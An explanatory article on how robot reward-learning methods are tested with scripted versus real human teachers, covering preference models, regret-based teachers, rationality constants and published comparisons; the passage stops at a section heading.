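# Simulated and Real Human Teachers in the Evaluation of Robot Reward Learning

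## How is a robot reward learner tested, and who plays the teacher?

Reward learning is a family of methods for teaching a robot a goal that nobody has written down as a formula. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error, and an engineer supplies the reward function, a rule that scores each moment of behaviour, higher for better. This works when the engineer can write the rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as jobs where it probably doesn't, because a formula that roughly captures the job will often reward behaviour nobody wanted. In reward learning, a teacher instead reacts to what the robot does, a program infers a reward function from those reactions, and the robot optimises that function.

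The teacher can be a person at a screen, but in many published tests it is a program that has the correct reward function and uses it to generate answers.

### The loop

Christiano and colleagues built the version of the loop that much later work starts from. It runs three processes at the same time. In the first, the robot acts under its current policy (the function that turns what it senses into what it does), and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the reward predicted by the reward model, a neural network that scores each moment of behaviour. In the second, the program cuts the robot's recorded behaviour into segments of one or two seconds, shows the teacher two of them, and asks which is better (a preference query). The teacher can pick either one, call them equal, or say they can't be compared, in which case the program drops the pair. The third process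 fits the reward model to all the answers so far. The robot then trains on the updated model, behaves differently, and produces new segments for the teacher to compare.

To choose which pairs to show the teacher, Christiano and colleagues trained three copies of the reward model, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and kept the pairs on which the copies' predictions differed most. On some tasks, this did worse than picking pairs at random.

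The questions have to continue while the robot trains. When the same team asked all its questions at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the video game Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score any, and played the same volley forever. The teacher needs to judge the clips the robot produces later, which differ from one training run to the next.

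A fair test also has to remove other sources of information about the goal. Many simulated robot tasks end the episode (one complete attempt at the task) when the robot falls over, which reveals something about the goal. Christiano and colleagues removed these early endings so that the learner had to learn the goal from the teacher alone.

### From answers to a reward function

The step from "this clip is better" to a numerical reward needs an assumption about how teachers choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons. Write $R(\sigma)$ for the return of segment $\sigma$, meaning the sum of its rewards. The model sets the probability that the teacher prefers the first segment to the second at

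$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\beta R(\sigma^1)} + e^{\beta R(\sigma^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(R(\sigma^1) - R(\sigma^2))}}$$

The rationality constant $\beta$ sets how reliably the modelled teacher picks the segment with the higher return. Suppose two segments have returns of 12 and 10, a difference of 2. With $\beta = 1$, the teacher picks the better segment with probability $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or about 0.88. With $\beta = 0.1$ the probability falls to about 0.55, and with $\beta = 0$ the teacher chooses at random. As $\beta$ grows, the probability approaches 1.

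The formula depends only on the difference in returns. Clips worth 1,012 and 1,010 get the same 0.88, so comparisons between segments of equal length cannot determine the zero point of the reward, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to average zero. Because $\beta$ multiplies the return, its value is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards. Returns of 120 and 100 with $\beta = 0.1$ give the same teacher as 12 and 10 with $\beta = 1$. A value of 1 can therefore describe a careful teacher on one task and a nearly random one on another.

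To fit the reward model, the program puts the model's own predicted returns into the formula and adjusts the network until the probabilities agree with the answers. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(\sigma^1,\,\sigma^2,\,\mu)} \Big[\, \mu(1)\ln P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + \mu(2)\ln P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1) \,\Big]$$

where $\mu$ records the answer: (1, 0) if the teacher chose the first segment, (0, 1) for the second, and (½, ½) for a tie. If the reward model predicts returns of 12 and 10 and the teacher did choose the first, that pair adds $-\ln 0.88$, about 0.13, to the loss. If the teacher chose the second, it adds about 2.13. Surprising answers cost more, and training moves the predicted returns to make the answers less surprising.

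Christiano and colleagues adjusted this formula for human raters. The formula implies that mistakes vanish once one clip is far better than the other, but people occasionally slip even on easy pairs. The learner therefore assumed that one answer in ten was a coin toss, which caps the probability at 0.95 and lowers the example's 0.88 to about 0.84.

### Kinds of feedback

A preference is a judgement of which of two segments is better. A score is a number for a single segment, for instance from 1 to 10. Binary approval is a +1 or −1 for what the robot has just done. A correction is better behaviour that the teacher supplies to replace poor behaviour, as when a person pushes the robot's arm to where it should have gone.

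Preferences are the most common feedback partly because people find them easier to give. Christiano and colleagues found that people compared clips much more consistently than they scored them. But Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, point out that "which do you prefer?" has no clear answer if one attempt at a task is faster and the other safer. They had annotators name the qualities they were judging and compare attempts on each one, for jobs such as folding shorts and setting a table with a real robot arm. Recent work also studies corrections. In *OHP-RL* (2026), a human operator steps in when a real arm that is trying to press a bell strays towards an unsafe position, and the learning program treats each intervention as a sign of what the operator prefers.

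A program can produce any of these types of feedback. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated scores by sorting segments into ten equal-width bands of return and giving the top band a 10. For corrections, they started a trained expert policy from the same situation as the original segment and kept its attempt only if it earned a higher return. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) simulates users with different preferences. One wants a delivery robot to pass through the low gap in a wall, another wants the high gap, and each takes over when the robot heads for the wrong one.

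### Scripted teachers, perfect oracles and people

A scripted teacher is a program that computes its answers from a known reward function, sometimes with deliberate errors. This function is normally the task reward, which the designers of a benchmark task wrote and experimenters treat as the true goal. To answer a preference query, the program adds up the task reward over each clip and compares the totals.

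The simplest scripted teacher is the perfect oracle, which makes no errors. Given two clips with rewards of 12 and 10, it always picks the first, and it would do the same if the rewards were 10.001 and 10. *Modeling Variation in Human Feedback with User Inputs* (Huang, Aronson and Short, 2024) surveyed robot-learning papers and found simulated feedback in most of those it covered. It describes perfect oracles as dense, instantaneous and error-free, meaning that they react to everything, without delay, and are always right by their own reward function. People look away, hesitate, misread clips or want something slightly different from what the task's designer intended.

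Human teachers in an experiment sometimes teach a goal set by the researchers rather than their own. In the user study of *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), participants first watched three robot trajectories chosen under the researchers' reward function and then answered ten preference queries for each of two tasks. Participants used their own judgement to answer, but the researchers could still check the result against a known answer, as they would with a simulated teacher, because they had set the goal.

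The marking itself usually goes as follows. The learner never sees the task reward directly. After training, the experimenters let the robot act, add up the task reward it earns, and compare the sum with what an ordinary reinforcement learner earns when it trains on the task reward itself. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from preferences, use the ratio:

$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{\text{average return after learning from the teacher}}{\text{average return after learning from the task reward}}$$

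If the reward learner earns 800 where the ordinary learner earns 1,000, the normalised return is 0.8. This value can exceed 1. Christiano and colleagues' learner, given 1,400 answers from a perfect oracle, did slightly better on simulated robots than a learner trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also credited the steps that usually lead to success. For tasks with a clear finish, such as pressing a button, experimenters often report the share of successful attempts instead. All of these scores treat the task reward as the standard of good behaviour, which is harmless when the teacher is scripted but much less clearly so when the teacher is a person.

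### Why simulate?

Lee and colleagues say that real human feedback would be ideal, but they do without it because experiments with people are slow and nobody can read the reward function in a person's head, which leaves nothing exact to score against. A scripted teacher answers at once, and its reward function is known exactly. Metz and colleagues add that scripted teachers make experiments reproducible. Another laboratory can run the same program and get the same teacher, whereas people differ from each other and the same person may answer differently a week later. In one of Christiano and colleagues' experiments with human feedback, a one-legged hopping robot progressed irregularly because a single contractor had strayed from the usual labelling schedule.

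Comparing algorithms with human teachers takes far more of their time than a single training session does. Contractors in that 2017 work took three to five seconds per query, so the 700 answers that were enough for a simulated robot to learn to walk took about an hour. But training depends on random starting conditions, so a fair comparison needs several runs, each a complete training from one random seed. A modest experiment might compare two algorithms on four tasks, with ten runs of each algorithm on each task and 1,000 answers per run. That makes 80 runs and 80,000 answers, or about 111 hours of judging clips at five seconds per answer. The runs cannot share answers, since each robot produces its own clips. Lee and colleagues' budgets went from 500 queries per run up to 20,000 on the robot-arm tasks. At the same pace, a person would need almost 28 hours to answer 20,000 queries for a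 single run.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage cost about $36, so the 111 hours would cost roughly $800, excluding recruitment and supervision. Repetition is a bigger obstacle than money, because an algorithm goes through dozens of versions before publication. Each version changes what the robot does, so people have to give new answers. Human results therefore tend to be sparse, if they exist at all. Christiano and colleagues averaged five runs for each simulated-robot curve that used the perfect oracle, but plotted a single run for each that used people.

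A robot can instead learn from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour. It then produces no new clips during training, so people need to label the collection only once. Most testing still relies on a scripted teacher, even with this approach. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested their method on 16 simulated control tasks with a scripted teacher, 2,000 pairs of segments and five runs. For human judgement, they used existing sets of labels on two kinds of task, handling a pen and pressing a button.

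### The Oz of Wizard

An explicit defence of simulating the human predates the deep-learning version of the practice. Researchers in human-robot interaction had long used the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a hidden experimenter operates the robot while a real participant believes it acts alone. In 2009, Steinfeld, Jenkins and Scassellati argued in *The Oz of Wizard* for the reverse, testing real robot technology with a simulated human. They thought it inconsistent that reviewers readily accepted Wizard of Oz studies but were suspicious of studies with simulated humans, because guessing how people will behave is no riskier than guessing what future technology will do.

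The reasons given for simulating people were mostly practical. Human studies take time and money, and ethics review can last two or three times as long as a development cycle. For example, a specialist in mechanical hands may want to know how reliable a gripping algorithm is. Testing it in thousands of handshakes with a wide range of people would cost too much, the hand could break somebody's fingers, and there may be no adequate database of human hand motions. In that case, a rough model of the human hand is better than nothing.

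They considered a simplified human model acceptable only when human participation was very risky or logistically infeasible and no precise model of the human was available. They made an exception for early development, but wanted results from rough models published only as grounds for moving on to better models or real participants.

Huang and colleagues trace today's simulated teachers to this proposal, though it may have anticipated them more than influenced them, as neither Christiano and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues cite it. The guidelines fit reward learning awkwardly. Watching two short clips and pressing a key is hardly dangerous, so the case for a scripted teacher depends on logistics. That case is strong for the fortieth version of an algorithm but weak for the final one, when 111 hours of labelling is inconvenient but possible. Steinfeld and colleagues used the name "Wizard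 nor Oz" for studies that simulate the robot, the human and the surroundings together, and called this the least desirable approach. A perfect oracle judging a simulated walker looks much like that. The learning algorithm being tested is real, but it learns from the teacher, and the teacher changes when the robot leaves the laboratory. This leaves open when success with a simulated teacher predicts success with people.

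## What does a test show when the teacher and the learner share one model of people?

A common test of a preference learner uses the Bradley-Terry model both to simulate the teacher and to learn from it. The experimenter uses the model to turn the task reward into answer probabilities, then samples the teacher's answers from them. The learner fits a reward function to those answers, assuming that exactly this kind of teacher gave them. Using a perfect oracle instead changes little, since an oracle is the same teacher with the rationality constant taken to infinity. In both cases, the learner's model of the teacher is correct because the experimenter designed the teacher to match it.

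Researchers know the limits of testing a learner on a simulated teacher that shares its model of people, but they mostly do it anyway. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) warns that the Bradley-Terry assumption can be limiting, but uses that model both to generate its test preferences and to fit the reward. The match is closer in *Asking Smarter Questions*, where the robot tells its teacher which aspects of the task to attend to. The learner assumes that the teacher then ignores everything else, and the simulated teacher does exactly that.

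A test is still worth running when the simulated teacher and the learner share one model of people. If the learner can't recover the reward from answers that satisfy all its assumptions, it has a bug or needs more answers than people will give. The test can also show that the estimate converges on the right reward as answers accumulate, and how many queries a selection rule would save if people behaved as the model predicts.

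A test in which the teacher and the learner share one model can even expose a flaw in that model. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proved that a learner sometimes can't work out the best behaviour from a teacher who compares returns, even with unlimited answers. Suppose a robot can take a safe action worth 0, or a gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal chance. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the robot should take it. If the win were only 9, the average would be -0.5 and the robot should not. But a perfect oracle that compares single outcomes ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so the learner can't tell from its answers whether to gamble. A noisy teacher does better here because it makes more mistakes when outcomes are close in value, so the learner can use its error rate to infer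 how far apart they are.

The test can't establish that people answer the way the formula describes. More runs don't help, because no person takes part in any of them.

### Two teachers in a corridor

The formula needs one number per segment, and return is only one candidate. Knox and colleagues proposed regret, the shortfall from the best possible behaviour. Write $V^*(s)$ for the most reward the robot can still collect from situation $s$. In a world without chance events, a segment that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_T$ has

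$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \big[R(\sigma) + V^*(s_T)\big]$$

A flawless segment has a regret of zero wherever it starts. The regret-based teacher uses the same curve as before, but applies it to the difference in regret instead of the difference in return, and prefers the segment with lower regret.

A robot moves along a corridor with a goal at one end. Each move subtracts 1 from its reward, and entering the goal adds 10 and ends the episode, so a robot $d$ moves from the goal can still collect $10 - d$. In segment A, the robot starts six moves from the goal and takes three steps straight towards it. In segment B, it starts one move from the goal, steps away, steps back and then enters.

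| Segment | Value at start | Return | Value at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −3 | 7 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 7 | 0 | 2 |

With $\beta = 1$, a teacher who compares returns picks B practically every time. A teacher who compares regret picks A with probability 0.88, because B's higher return comes only from starting next to the goal. Knox and colleagues give a more dramatic case. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't yet hit it, and in the other, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the scrape incurs a penalty within the clips, so a teacher who compares returns prefers the car that is about to crash.

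A learner that assumes the regret-based teacher's answers depend on returns will look for a reward per move whose sums explain those answers. The rewards that fit are the shortfalls of the individual moves, which are 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away, because a step away wastes one move and needs another to undo it. The learner treats these shortfalls as the true rewards, so it infers that the last step into the goal is worth no more than any other forward step and misses the bonus of 10.

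The robot still walks to the goal, however. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) proved in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that this holds generally if the learner gets the shortfalls exactly right ("advantage" is the technical name for the negated shortfall). The mistaken reward even speeds up training, since the robot gets immediate feedback on whether each move was the right one.

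Comparisons between segments of equal length do not determine the reward's zero point, which causes a problem. If 1.5 is added to the reward for every move, a forward step earns 1.5 and a backward step earns −0.5. All the answers are exactly as probable as before, but one step back and one forward now earn 1 together, so a robot with unlimited time will go back and forth forever and never enter the goal. Knox and colleagues used the reward on such round trips to predict when the mistaken learner would do better or worse than one that used the shortfalls correctly. The two performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs in small grid worlds, and the prediction was right in 73 of those. Adding zero-reward steps after the end of each episode reduces the problem but does not remove it.

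The learned reward values also fit only the original layout. If somebody blocks the corridor so that the only route first leads backwards, the true reward still describes the task, but the learned reward subtracts 2 for each step back and nothing for pushing against the obstacle. A good score in the original corridor would not reveal this problem.

### Which teacher do people resemble?

For a 2022 study, Knox and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs, to judge how a delivery van moved on a ten-by-ten grid. The van gained 50 for reaching the destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Each move subtracted 1 or 2, depending on the road surface, while coins added 1 and roadblocks subtracted 1. Participants learned these values as dollar amounts and drove the van themselves before comparing 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers dropped anyone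 who scored poorly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

Because the participants had learned a known reward, the researchers could calculate the return and regret of every clip. They used cross-entropy loss to measure how well each model predicted answers it hadn't been fitted to. The loss was 0.69 for random guessing, 0.62 for the return model and 0.57 for the regret model. The two models' losses correspond to a typical probability of about 0.54 and 0.57 for the answer a person actually gave, so the regret model did better, but neither predicts individual answers well. Part of the remaining error is unavoidable, because an answer of "same" has a loss of at least 0.69 under any model.

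Another analysis is more persuasive to a reader who doubts the return model. Among pairs with the same difference in return, participants still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more. The return model can't explain this preference, because it assumes that only the difference in return matters.

A learner can still do well with the wrong model if it has enough data. The regret and return models both always led to near-optimal driving with about 180 answers or more, though the regret model did so more often with roughly 18 to 90. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve the return-based learner's results. Without that batch, it drove worse than a van moving at random.

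These results all come from one map, whose rules participants had just learned. A person judging a robot arm has no list of dollar amounts and may not know what perfect behaviour would look like. *SP3O* (2026) similarly objects that the regret model assumes the teacher understands how the world responds to any behaviour. It proposes a teacher who understands only what tends to follow under the robot's current policy. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), which is about language models, points out that people's preferences can also run in circles, with A over B, B over C and C over A, when different qualities decide different comparisons. No model that gives each segment a single score can reproduce such a cycle.

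Another option is to change how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of doing this without changing participants' goals. They displayed the return or regret of each clip, trained participants to apply one of the two measures, or reworded the question. Displaying the numbers and training people both brought answers close to the intended model, but the numbers can be displayed only when somebody already knows the reward. In a follow-up, participants who had to apply their training to a new task no longer conformed to one of the models, perhaps because they were tired. Rewording the question helped only for some models in some settings. So how well a preference model fits people depends partly on the interface and the instructions, and a model that fits well in one laboratory may not fit when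 the interface changes.

### What labellers believe about the robot

Return and regret teachers do not account for the robot's ability, and the regret calculation even assumes that the robot will behave perfectly once the clip ends. A person watching a car take a fast road along a cliff may well prefer the slow inland road because they doubt that this car can stay on the cliff road.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, put this doubt into the model. Their teacher judges each action by what would follow if the robot behaved as the teacher expects it to, where the regret model has it behave perfectly. They also bounded the damage from a wrong expectation. If the labeller's estimate of the value of one action is off by $\delta$ from the ideal belief, the trained robot loses at most

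$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

of its expected return, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of 1 costs at most 10. The proof covers a simple case, with single-step clips, noiseless answers and a robot that can learn each situation separately.

The next experiment used a simulated grid with cliffs and a robot that made a random move some fixed share of the time. When the robot made no random moves, its average return was 7.92 if the labeller knew this and 3.47 if the labeller expected random moves half the time. When the robot did move randomly half the time, a labeller who expected no random moves taught it to walk near the cliffs, and its average return was −8.45, versus −7.36 with an accurate labeller. But when one move in ten was random, the robot did better with the labeller who expected none, averaging 3.11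 versus 1.47 with the accurate labeller.

Real labellers may carry such beliefs into their answers. Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people to judge simulated driving. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of legal drives, each with a faster and a more cautious option. After quality checks and balancing, 46 people remained in each group. Those who had seen the crash favoured caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), though the researchers class the difference as small. The group without a video did not differ significantly from either.

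This evidence is modest, partly because the analysis counted only answers given with extreme confidence. The researchers call the analysis conservative because of its strict statistical correction, but that correction doesn't make up for choosing which answers to count. A crash video might also make people more careful about driving in general. Participants' written comments on the car's skills were more negative after the crash, which favours the explanation that their beliefs about the car changed but doesn't settle it. If the effect is real, it matters for ordinary training, where labellers watch the robot fail for hours at the start. Their standards may drift as the robot improves, while a scripted teacher's stay fixed.

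### How much harm does a wrong model do?

In the corridor, a badly wrong model of the person was nearly harmless. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied more generally how far the inferred reward can lie from the true one when the model is wrong. They measured the gap between the assumed and the actual person by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Their theory concerns demonstrations, where the person performs the task, so it applies to comparisons only by analogy.

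In the worst case, a demonstrator can differ from the learner's model by an arbitrarily small amount in every situation and still lead the learner to a badly wrong reward. The construction of such a demonstrator relies on continuous actions, such as a steering angle. It changes the demonstrator's probabilities only in extremely narrow bands around the recorded actions. The bands contain almost no probability, so the overall behaviour hardly changes, but all the data fall inside them, and the learner fits its reward to the data. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, since a person's quirks would have to coincide with the recorded actions.

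Their more hopeful result needs an extra condition, strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the reward for an option rises, a person who has come to prefer it must not switch back. More reward for chocolate should never send a chocolate-lover to vanilla. Under this condition,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

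where $\theta^*$ and $\tilde\theta$ are the true and inferred reward parameters, $\pi^*$ and $\tilde\pi$ the actual and assumed behaviour, and $c$ measures how strongly the condition holds. The left side is a squared distance, so halving the guaranteed distance takes a model with a quarter of the divergence. Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.

Their experiments agreed with the hopeful result. The researchers simulated demonstrators who underestimated chance, cared too little about the future or were still learning the task, and the error in the learned reward shrank as the assumed model approached the demonstrator. The error also shrank with data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. In that test, however, the researchers trained a program to imitate the pooled recordings and treated the program as the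 true person, so the test involved real people only indirectly.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) gives a less encouraging result for people who are still learning. If all that is known about a person is that their average shortfall eventually falls to zero, their behaviour reveals which action they prefer in each situation but nothing general about how they rank the other actions.

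A learner may have the right formula for the teacher's choices but the wrong rationality constant. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that overestimating this constant does much more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a teacher compares two segments and picks the one whose return is lower by 2. A learner that assumes $\beta = 1$ gives this mistake a probability of 0.12 under the true reward. With $\beta = 5$ the probability is about 0.00005, so one mistake nearly rules out the true reward. With $\beta = 0.1$ it is 0.45, so the mistake barely changes the learner's estimate. The constant matters most for learners that fix the scale of the reward, since a network that can rescale its rewards can compensate for a wrong value.

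Ghosal and colleagues estimated the constant by first asking teachers for feedback under a few known reward functions. This helped with simulated teachers who were short-sighted or fixated on the most intense moments, but not with over-optimistic ones. Even when it helped, a learner that knew the exact bias often did much better. In a study with seven people, fitting the constant improved learning from demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult with slippery controls. It made little difference for comparisons, where people were already close to perfect.

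### When the assumed model also picks the questions

Active query selection is especially sensitive to errors in the model of people. For each candidate pair, the learner calculates how much the answer should reduce its uncertainty about the reward, and it asks about the pair with the largest expected reduction. A wrong model therefore affects which questions the learner asks as well as how it interprets the answers, whereas with randomly chosen questions it affects only the interpretation. The choice of questions is affected because the calculation depends on the assumed probability of each answer.

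Suppose two segments differ in return by 0.5. A learner that assumes $\beta = 10$ predicts that the teacher will pick the better one with probability 0.993, so it treats the question as informative. A person with $\beta = 0.5$ picks the better one with probability 0.56. The learner may then use its limited queries on near-ties and treat nearly random answers as strong preferences.

Ghosal and colleagues separated the two effects by setting the constant independently for choosing queries and for interpreting the answers, using either the correct value or the default of 1. When simulated teachers gave poor demonstrations but reliable comparisons, the constant used for choosing queries mattered greatly, because the default understated how reliable the comparisons were. When the default overstated the reliability of every kind of feedback, the constant used for interpretation had the significant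 effect.

The method in *Asking Smarter Questions* starts from a reward estimate that is deliberately uncertain about whatever the person's earlier demonstrations covered poorly, so that its queries target those gaps. In simulation, this beat standard active learning by up to 30.8% when queries were few. The robot can also ask the person to focus on one feature, such as how close a coffee mug passes to somebody. The learner then ignores every other feature, even if the two clips being compared also differ in how close the mug comes to a laptop. If the laptop influences the person's answer anyway, the learner will attribute that answer to the wrong feature. The simulated human is never influenced in this way, so the user study is better evidence for the method. In that study, the starting estimate and the explanations also each significantly improved the recovered reward.

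### Testing with a teacher the learner does not assume

Scripted teachers are useful because they help an experimenter isolate the cause of a failure. When a learner fails with people, the cause might be too few answers, careless labellers, poor training of the robot or a wrong model of the teacher, and the experimenter often can't tell which. With a scripted teacher, the experimenter can change one of these and hold the rest fixed. Hong and colleagues could plot reward error against the size of a bias only because they had set the bias themselves. Even an openly circular experiment can be useful. In 100 random grid worlds, Knox and colleagues had the return and regret models each learn from answers generated by that same model, and the regret model reached near-optimal behaviour more often at every amount of data. They fairly described this as a measure of how well each model could do if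 people followed it perfectly.

A simulated teacher does not have to share the learner's model of people. In 2023, Knox and colleagues gave answers from a regret-based teacher to a learner that assumed preferences depend on returns. Ghosal and colleagues used short-sighted and optimistic teachers that no value of the rationality constant describes, and B-Pref's scripted teachers make deliberate errors. Such a test takes little more work than the circular one, in which teacher and learner share a model, because only the program that produces the answers has to change. For an active method, it would be sensible to report the advantage over random questions with both a matching and a mismatched teacher. An advantage that disappears with the mismatched teacher probably came from the shared model.

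The remedy is partial because researchers can test only the mismatches they think of. An experiment that compares return-based and regret-based simulated teachers could not have revealed that a crash video changes people's answers, because neither teacher model includes beliefs about the robot. Even a small overlooked mismatch can matter, since Hong and colleagues' worst case shows that a teacher close to the assumed one can still cause serious errors in the learned reward.

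## How do results change when people replace a scripted teacher?

To find mismatches that nobody thought to simulate, researchers can train the same learner twice on one task, once with a scripted teacher and once with people, and score both robots by the task reward. Few papers report such a comparison, and the human teachers are often the researchers themselves. In the published results, robots taught by people usually score slightly lower than those taught by the script, though they score much lower on some tasks and higher on a few.

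### Contractors and simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues trained learners on eight simulated robot tasks, using either 700 human answers per task or 350, 700 or 1,400 answers from a perfect oracle. People did clearly better than the oracle on one task, which uses a four-legged robot called Ant. On the other tasks, they ranged from half as efficient as the oracle to equally efficient, so in the worst case 700 human answers taught the robot about as much as 350 from the oracle.

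Each task had only one run with human labels, and training on learned rewards was less stable than ordinary training, so that run could easily have landed well above or below the average. Contractors who knew neither the tasks nor the algorithm labelled six of the eight tasks. The team ran short of time, so one author labelled the other two, a robot arm reaching for a target and a running "cheetah".

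Christiano and colleagues had also removed one likely source of disagreement between the oracle and the contractors before the test began. The standard rewards for these tasks subtract points for large torques, the turning forces at the robot's joints. A person watching a clip can't see torque, so the researchers dropped the penalty. If the oracle's rewards had included it, the gap would probably have been wider.

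They ran a similar comparison on seven Atari video games, with 5,500 human answers per game. Programs trained on human answers did about as well as those trained on the same number of oracle answers, or slightly worse, and often matched those trained on 40% fewer oracle answers, or about 3,300. Again there was one human run, against three for the oracle. In Qbert, the human-taught program never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to follow. In the driving game Enduro, the human-taught program beat an ordinary reinforcement learner trained on the game's own score. An untrained program acting at random rarely passes another car, so it learns little from the score, whereas the human teachers gave credit for any progress towards passing one.

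### When the researchers are the teachers

*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed comparison, using 12 sets of recorded behaviour. Four show the ant robot finding its way through a maze, four show a one-legged hopper or a two-legged walker, and four show a robot arm lifting a cube or moving a can. The paper's "real human teachers" were the authors, who chose themselves because they know robotics and because labels from crowd workers can be noisy. They labelled between 100 and 1,000 pairs of three-second clips per set, and report that most sets took ten minutes at most, including some with 500 pairs. That leaves at most 1.2 seconds per pair, so either the labelling was hasty or the reported times are wrong.

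Kim and colleagues wanted to test a new reward model, so they trained three models on both kinds of labels. The plain model scores each moment by itself and adds up the scores, as in the standard formula. The memory model scores each moment in the light of what came before, but still counts all moments equally. Preference Transformer also uses what came before, and it gives each moment a weight:

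$$\hat R(\sigma) = \sum_{t} w_t \, \hat r_t$$

Here $\hat r_t$ depends on the segment up to time $t$, while the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole segment, so a fall can count for more than an ordinary stride. If all the weights are 1 and $\hat r_t$ does not depend on earlier steps, this reduces to the plain model.

The scripted teacher was a perfect oracle. The table gives the published averages over eight runs. Scores for the maze, hopper and walker are scaled so that 0 matches a robot acting at random and 100 matches an expert. Scores for the arm are success rates in percent.

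| Tasks | Teacher | Plain model | Memory model | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Script | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| Maze | Authors | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopper and walker | Script | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
| Hopper and walker | Authors | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | Script | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |
| Robot arm | Authors | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

Averaged over all 12 sets, the plain model loses about 9 points when the authors' labels replace the script's, the memory model loses about 11, and Preference Transformer loses nothing. On the hopper and walker, the memory model is the best of the three with the script, but Preference Transformer beats it by almost 13 points with the authors' labels, so someone who had tested only with the script would have picked the wrong model for these teachers.

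Individual scores changed much more than the averages, in both directions. On one recording of the large maze, Preference Transformer's score rose from 23.1 with the script's labels to 42.4 with the authors' labels, but on another recording of the same maze it fell from 44.5 to 19.6. The plain model's score on one of the hopper sets fell from 62.8 to 11.6. Across the 36 pairings of a model with a data set, the authors' labels gave a lower score than the script's in 24, a higher score in 11, and the same score in one.

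Kim and colleagues also checked how often the two teachers agreed, and described the disagreement as "quite high" on every task. In one pair of maze clips, the authors considered which way the ant was heading, but the scripted teacher did not. In another, the scripted teacher preferred an ant that was closer to the goal even though it had flipped over. The return-based teacher in the corridor had the same weakness.

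The authors noticed direction partly because their written instructions told them to mark down an ant that was heading away from the goal or had fallen, even if it was closer to the goal than the other ant. They also designed the reward model, wrote these instructions, labelled the clips and later judged the trained robots in blind comparisons. So the study shows that Preference Transformer suits teachers who think about the task as its designers do, but not whether it would suit other people equally well.

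### When the algorithm changes the answer

An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, found a gap in the other direction. Their method, DPPO, trains the robot's policy without a reward model, adjusting it so that its actions stay closer to the preferred segment in each pair than to the rejected one. They compared DPPO with the Preference Transformer reward model combined with either IQL or CQL, two standard algorithms for training on recorded behaviour. They reused the labels of Kim and colleagues where these existed and collected new ones for the remaining tasks. For the cheetah robot, the labellers were again the authors.

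DPPO and the IQL combination performed about as well with scripted labels as with human labels, but the CQL combination did much worse with scripted ones. Both combinations use the same kind of reward model, so whether human labels worked better than scripted labels depended on the algorithm that later trained the robot. An and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't treat the two kinds of labels as interchangeable. That seems right, although the difference appeared in one baseline with five runs, and even with human labels that baseline had the lowest average of the three methods on the walking and running tasks.

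The same paper gives a reason to distrust the maze results. Each episode in the maze recordings has its own randomly chosen goal, but a bug in the benchmark makes the test always use the same goal. A teacher who correctly judges a clip by its own episode's goal can therefore mislead the robot about the goal in the test. When An and colleagues corrected the bug, IQL trained on the task reward scored between 1.5 and 14.5, down from between 55 and 66. It is also unclear what the scripted teacher was comparing in the maze. Kim and colleagues describe the maze reward as zero except near the goal, yet their scripted teacher favoured the ant closer to the goal in a pair where one had flipped over. The large differences between teachers in the maze may therefore be due as much to the benchmark as to the teachers.

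### Ten labels per task

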